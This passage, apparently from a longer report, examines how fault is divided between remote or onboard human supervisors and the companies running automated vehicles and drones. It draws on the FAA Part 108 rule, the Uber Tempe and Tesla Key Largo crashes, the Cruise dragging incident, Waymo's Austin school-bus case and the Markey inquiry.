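Other critics are more concerned about the loss of manual control. DLA Piper reports that commenters told the FAA the proposal would remove human intervention as a last safeguard and stop operations that depend on skilled pilots. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the Forest Service, wrote that the proposal "appears to ignore manual flight control". It thought automated drones could watch a wildfire from a distance and carry supplies, but that the rule would stop closer tactical work. Government agencies can fly some missions under separate rules for public aircraft, but the department did not think those rules would be enough to protect public safety programmes. Iowa's transport department asked the FAA to let it keep using its existing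 drones with manual controls for short flights.

Manual control is probably most valuable in work like this, where one pilot flies one drone nearby and the plan changes by the minute. It would help less for a coordinator watching 20 delivery drones, who could not steer one by hand and properly supervise the other 19. A distant pilot also depends on the video link, so a fault that cuts the link also disables manual control. If the hospital's drone had lost only its route and the link still worked, a pilot with manual controls might have prevented the pedestrian's injury.

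Instead of a manual safeguard, the FAA would require a more reliable aircraft, but at least one manufacturer doubts that small drones can meet the standard. Huber reports that EagleNXT objected to a draft requirement that "no single failure shall result in loss of flight or control". The company argued that full redundancy was neither technically nor economically feasible for drones under 55 pounds, which is also the weight limit for delivery drones under a permit. If the FAA relaxed that requirement and still left out manual control, the coordinator would have fewer ways to deal with a drone that was more likely to fail.

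The FAA could keep manual controls without making the person who uses them responsible for the whole operation, though critics often ask it to do both. One proposal on DroneXL would leave Part 108 largely as it is but add a separate track for low-risk flights, which a certificated remote pilot in command would fly by hand or along simple programmed routes. That would suit a surveyor with one drone. For a large fleet, it would make more sense to let coordinators take over a single drone in an emergency and keep the company responsible for giving them the time and training to do it.

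The main pilot associations, by contrast, object mostly to a provision that would, in some places, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. In a statement published by AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, its airspace director Jim McClay said drone operators must share the responsibility to detect and avoid other aircraft. Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that the groups also criticise the relaxed training and oversight of drone operators.

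Making a company responsible will not improve safety much unless the FAA can find out what the company is doing. CSIS supports the change but warns that expanding BVLOS flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could damage public confidence. Moving responsibility from the pilot to the company also changes very little when one person owns the business, supervises it and operates its drones.

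### Status in December 2026

The FAA missed Congress's September 2024 deadline for publishing a proposal. Congress also required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal's publication, which makes that deadline 7 December 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations, received the final rule on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text is not public, so it is not yet known whether the FAA has restored the role of pilot, allowed manual control or set a maximum number of drones per coordinator.

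The most recent public consultation gives little sign that those points will change. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days on seven questions. Adams and Reese's *Part 108 Update* (2026) says these concern how aircraft broadcast their position and how drones detect and avoid them. Until a final rule takes effect, even if the December deadline is missed, BVLOS flights under Part 107 will still need a waiver and a certificated remote pilot in command.

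## Tempe and Key Largo: how fault was divided between a driver and an automated car

Courts have seldom divided responsibility between a remote worker and an automated machine. They have more experience with people inside automated cars, and two fatal crashes of this kind are unusually well documented. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Federal investigators criticised both the employee and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the employee. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a man using Tesla's Autopilot in his own car killed a young woman, and a jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault.

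Both people had much the same task as a remote supervisor, except that they sat in the car.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Uber required the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's data and cabin camera.

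| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser sensing) registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
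| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

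When the software finally predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. Vasquez was supposed to take over during that second, but she received no alert when it began. If, after the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact.

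The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's system switched on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, a standard car of the same model either missed a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly.

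Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, part of her distraction came from the job. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She had told its investigators she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

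The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second employee in each car to record unusual events. It then had the driver do the recording too, using a simplified tablet, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the second employee's role.

Uber also had a camera pointed at each operator but seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

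### What investigators and prosecutors did

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system closely when it rarely fails, as contributing factors. The board called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect" of this complacency, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Ranking her failure above Uber's is therefore slightly odd. If looking away is typical, Uber could have predicted it across its 254 operators in Tempe, and only Uber could have put the second person back.

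The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor had ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, if the automation failed. The state had no process for checking these declarations. Companies with a person in the car did not have to make one, so Uber submitted none. Arizona accepted an operator's presence in place of evidence about the car, without checking whether the operator was paying attention.

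The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so criminal responsibility was a separate matter. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons. She may have thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, or only that the evidence would not support a conviction. She wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

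Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour after probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

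Both lawyers had a point. Vasquez had the information, time, skill and controls to prevent the crash, so she meets the four tests of meaningful oversight. She also knew that Uber banned phone use. She is therefore a less sympathetic example of the moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see what was wrong. But the four tests don't cover whether a person can stay attentive to a machine that almost never needs help. Uber assumed in its safety plan that she could, and she was the only party convicted of a crime when the plan failed.

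The plea also meant that no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so prosecutors did not need to prove that she caused Herzberg's death. At a homicide trial, her lawyers could have argued at length about the suppressed braking. No civil jury divided the fault either, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported.

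Uber changed its testing more than four years before Vasquez was convicted, so the conviction could not have prompted the changes. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited each to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in that seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second pause. The suspension, the investigation and the damage to Uber's reputation probably all contributed to these changes.

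### Key Largo: a driver, a dropped phone and 23 lockouts

George McGee bought his 2019 Tesla Model S partly to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Its Autopilot steered the car to keep it in its lane and adjusted its speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's six-level scale, so the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car.

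According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he did this. About a minute later, while he was reaching down for his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

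The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed a visual alert, which was of little use because McGee was looking at the floor. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the braking should have activated.

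Tesla had a strong case against McGee. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking", and later accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) away. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

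But McGee also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and Tesla had evidence that he was using Autopilot badly. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

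Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Only the first two reached the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main theories of defective design. One was that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was built for. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road. The car limited its speed there, so it had evidently detected that it was not on a highway. The other theory was that Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate, and the 23 strikeouts were good evidence for this.

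Tesla could answer the failure-to-warn claim by pointing to the manual, the message shown each time a driver switched on the steering, and the alert about braking. The plaintiffs argued that its advertising, including the name Autopilot, gave drivers the opposite impression. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla wrote that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The video was staged, and there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. He said that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not influenced his purchase. The marketing was therefore weaker evidence of what caused this crash than the strikeouts were.

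### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reported that the eight jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending. The law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

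The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of that, or about $42.6 million. McGee's 67% share is about $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant and the verdict does not make him pay it, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla owes all of that too, which brings its total to about $242.6 million, nearly twice the compensatory damages. Florida's rules for dividing damages could also matter in the Orlando drone case.

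The percentages alone therefore understate the pressure on Tesla to change its design. If Tesla had owed only compensatory damages, the driver's share of the fault would have cut its bill by two-thirds, but the punitive award more than cancelled that saving. The punitive award is also why the appeal matters so much to other manufacturers.

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective and that its warnings were extensive. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded against Tesla itself. That cap would be about $128 million and would reduce the total to about $170 million. If the cap were three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the $200 million punitive award would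 fall within it.

Bloom rejected the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief on 9 July arguing that manufacturers should have no duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a company could defend a weak driver-monitoring system by showing that its competitors' systems were no better. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) challenges only the punitive award, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. According to Electrek,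 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, and a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, and no decision has been reported since.

### How much applies to remote staff

Tempe is the closer match for a remote supervisor, because Uber hired Vasquez to watch the road and told her how to do it. A court could easily find that a remote supervisor who watched television had breached the same kind of duty. The comparison is much weaker for a remote assistant, who is not assigned to watch the road before a request arrives.

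Both crashes also show that late or badly placed warnings undermine supervision. The alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Over a remote link with a half-second delay, it would have reached the supervisor after the car had hit Herzberg. A company could not sensibly rely on such an alarm as its defence. It would need to alert the supervisor when the software first became uncertain, and accept more false alarms.

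The best evidence against Uber and Tesla showed that they could have known people were not watching the road. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, and Tesla had a log of McGee's strikeouts. An employer of remote staff can collect better evidence than either company because it controls the room, the screens and the length of the shift. If its records show that supervisors regularly miss alerts late at night and the employer does nothing, a claimant can argue that the next missed alert was foreseeable. This argument supports a claim against the employer but does not excuse the worker.

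The Tempe case is harder to apply to remote supervisors because the driver was physically in the car, where she could have seen more than its cameras showed. A police officer driving the same car slowly along the road at night could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away. On the video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg became visible only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that this was roughly the last moment a driver could have started braking and still stopped in time. A remote supervisor watching that video would have had almost no chance of preventing the collision, even with perfect attention and no latency. Better cameras would help, but a jury should look at what the supervisor's screen showed rather than assume that it matched the view through the windscreen.

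Vasquez and McGee could also take over immediately with a steering wheel and brake pedal. A remote driver has similar controls, but a remote assistant does not, so the main reason for assigning McGee 67% of the fault would mostly not apply to an assistant.

McGee was also a private driver who deliberately overrode the speed limit on Autopilot. He chose his car, route and speed, whereas a remote employee usually chooses none of these. If McGee had been a Tesla employee supervising the car, Tesla would have owed his 67% through vicarious liability as well as its own 33%, a total of $129 million before any punitive damages. If he had worked for a separate contractor, Tesla could have argued that the contractor owed McGee's share of $86.4 million. A company that runs automated cars therefore has a financial reason to hire its remote supervisors through another firm, even if that makes it harder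 to train them and check their work.

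## San Francisco and Austin: what remote staff saw and did in two robotaxi incidents

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used contractors in Arizona to assist its cars remotely. On 2 October 2023, some of them connected to a car in San Francisco while it was dragging an injured woman along the street, and had almost no time to act. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped in Austin, Texas, sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan to check whether there was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

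### The collision and the pullover

Most of the public evidence about the San Francisco crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

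At about 9.29 p.m. a Nissan and a Cruise car pulled away side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her 0.78 seconds after she landed, at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

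Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It also said the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's impact would have been enough, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact. The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and had predicted paths for them that could cross. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether one might hit the other.

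The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Just before the collision, its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, to reach a minimal risk condition. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

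The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never recognised them as part of a person. The car stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

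### What the staff in Arizona saw

The contractors worked in a control room in Scottsdale, each with three computer screens. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) reports that they worked ten-hour shifts and suggested routes to stuck cars. Nobody was continuously supervising the car that hit the woman.

Remote staff connected to the Cruise car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving again. It came to its final stop at 8.8 seconds, so they had about four seconds, on a slightly delayed feed, when they might have seen the dragging as it happened. The first recorded clip lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second clip that arrived at 9.32 p.m. also left out the dragging. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was not ready until 2.14 the next morning, and Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6.28.

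A Cruise employee interviewed the remote staff on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one recalled "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite show that, since a worker could have heard the bumps and seen the car pull over without realising that the woman was beneath it. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the question because Cruise had laid off both workers before the firm learned of them, and one declined an interview while the other did not reply. Another agent on duty that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had asked what they saw.

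No remote worker could have reacted in the twentieth of a second before the car moved off, whatever they saw. To cut the dragging short, they would have had to recognise what was happening and send a stop command within about four seconds, and Koopman's reconstruction mentions no such command. The workers had some of the information they needed but almost no time to act on it, so their oversight of the pullover was nominal.

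The car's design could have given them that time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise had a reason to prefer a quick pullover, because San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about its cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. But the crash had already caused a blockage, and a brief wait for a human answer would have added little to it.

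On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries and had walked to the pavement by herself, so the agent had a much easier case to handle than the remote staff in San Francisco did.

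Cruise's remote staff could not prevent the dragging, but they could have called for help. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise did. A bystander called 911 within two minutes, so the omission probably did the woman no further harm. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

The staff's knowledge did not reach the people who needed it either. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, based on information from the remote centre, and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer who had reviewed the centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

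Later that morning the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked Cruise whether its software or a remote assistant could have known that she was trapped. Cruise had not yet asked its remote staff. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that its team planned to explain the pullover by saying that remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", which made a pullover permissible. But the car had begun the pullover before any remote worker connected. The team never raised the subject with NHTSA. If it had given this explanation, it would have attributed the software's decision to contractors, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

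### Penalties for the reporting

Police considered the Nissan driver most at fault. Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews, so no jury divided the damages between Cruise, the Nissan driver and the woman. The fines that followed were all for what Cruise had told the authorities or failed to tell them.

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise representatives tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. They expected the video to "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and included it in the third, on 2 November. Journalists saw a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman,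 and Cruise told them the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. This was probably the most damaging penalty, and it was the only one based partly on how the car drove. Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

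The Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of omitting material facts, and the company offered $112,500 to settle. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The criminal case, two months later, involved a single charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Prosecutors normally drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms of such an agreement.

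The three sums total about $2.1 million. The criminal case also casts doubt on one of Quinn Emanuel's main findings. In January 2024 the firm, working for Cruise and General Motors, said the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

Punishing false reports is worthwhile because regulators rely on companies to tell them what remote staff saw. But a company could report every crash honestly and still run cars that move before anyone has checked the scene. In this case, regulators dealt with the driving through the permit suspension and a federal defect investigation. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and none of the penalties fell on the remote staff.

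### Austin: the car asks and the agent answers

In the Austin incident, the car at first responded correctly to a stopped school bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7.55 a.m. to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

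1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

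Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, so the automated car did no worse than the traffic around it. But it had been waiting correctly before it received the answer.

This account is preliminary because the NTSB was still investigating in September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. It has not said what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent took or why the agent answered "No". It has said that the car moved after receiving the answer, but not that the answer caused the movement. The sequence strongly suggests that it did, but the software might have moved the car without it.

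Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The Austin school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Another car passed a stopped bus in Austin two days after the January incident.

The agent seems to have been much better placed to prevent harm than the contractors in Arizona. The car was stationary, and a "Yes" would presumably have kept it there. If the picture was clear, the answer looks careless. If the camera view was poor, the agent should have had a way to say so, and the car should have waited until someone was sure. A mistaken "No" put children at risk, which is worse than the short delay a mistaken "Yes" would have caused. A second agent could have checked every "No" to this question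 at little cost.

A similar error had occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Three weeks after the Austin incident, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked who these workers were, how often they intervened and how long signals took to reach them. He also asked about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part.

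In their replies, the companies describe similar jobs under different names. Remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo says it judges agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage agents to answer quickly even when the car is safely stopped, as it was in Austin.

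Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. It nevertheless listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. The average of one agent per 43 vehicles is only a rough guide to workload, because not every vehicle is on the road at once and an agent helps one car for a few seconds before becoming available to help another.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They must hold a driving licence recognised by the Philippine authorities, but they don't need a US one. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no other company uses remote assistants overseas or has a substantial share of staff without a US licence. The report argues that a foreign licence is no substitute because road rules differ. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local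 road rules and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Requiring a US licence would not have prevented the error in Austin if, as seems likely, the agent in Michigan already held one.

The companies also reported very different delays. The table combines their letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Reported delay in milliseconds | Location of remote staff |
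|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 typically, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | Nevada |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California |

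Most of these figures cover only a signal travelling one way, not the time a person needs to look and answer, which Waymo says brings the total to "a matter of seconds". Markey's office points out that no federal standard limits the delay, so each company sets its own limit. Delay is a more serious problem for someone steering a car than for someone advising a stationary one. It would hardly have mattered in Austin, where the stop arms stayed extended the whole time.

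Even the fastest link in the table, with a delay of 80 milliseconds, would have been too slow in San Francisco, where Cruise's car paused for about 50 milliseconds before it moved. Waymo aims to alert its staff to a collision within about 100 milliseconds, but says its cars will pull over with or without human confirmation, which would limit the usefulness of a fast alert.

Six of the companies said their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. The exception, Tesla, said its staff may take direct control as a last resort if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. The worker is then a remote driver. Tesla uses this control to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said it had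 never used the tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, partly because the car resolves most questions before an agent answers. May Mobility said that companies count these sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop shows that the software had improved at one task, but it doesn't show how often the software needed help overall.

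A common definition would solve the problem May Mobility raised. Without the number of requests, nobody outside a company can estimate how long each worker has to answer or how often the answers are wrong. The mistake in Austin would be much more worrying if workers got one answer in a thousand wrong than if they got one in ten million wrong.

The companies disclosed little about past errors either. Motional said it had had no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to give details of individual incidents, although its agent's answer in Austin was the kind of event Markey had asked about. Zoox referred him to its public crash reports, but reports limited to crashes would omit an incident like the one in Austin.

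### Whether the car can reject bad advice

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo set out its position most fully in *Advice, not control* (2026), which explains that its agents respond to specific requests rather than watch over particular cars, and that the system can use or reject their suggestions. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's operations chief and a former navy pilot, rejects Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish.

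Markey's office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. It asked whether the agent had a US licence, whether a slow connection had delivered old information, and why the car had followed unsafe advice. Licensing and connection delay probably do not explain the incident, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus had not moved.

The third question is much more important, and the companies' examples suggest an answer. Motional says its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Waymo cites a video of a car that waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. In both cases the car can compare the advice with what its sensors detect. In Austin, the car requested a fact that its software could not determine with confidence. If the software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, it had no reliable way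 to detect that the answer "No" was wrong. There may also have been nothing in the car's path to make it stop.

The assurances may therefore be true of advice that would send a car into an obstacle, and the Austin incident is not evidence against that. But they do not hold for every kind of dangerous advice. If a child had stepped out from behind the bus after the car set off, the child's safety would have depended on the car's emergency braking. Waymo says its cars have had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. That is good evidence that the system as a whole is safe, but because the system includes the remote staff, the figure cannot show that their mistakes are harmless.

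If, as Waymo says, the software makes every driving decision, then the software decided to pass the bus, and Waymo is the obvious defendant. The company could not easily tell a jury both that the remote agent's answer was only advice and that the agent was to blame for what the car did next.

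## Driver or adviser: American law on remote robotaxi staff

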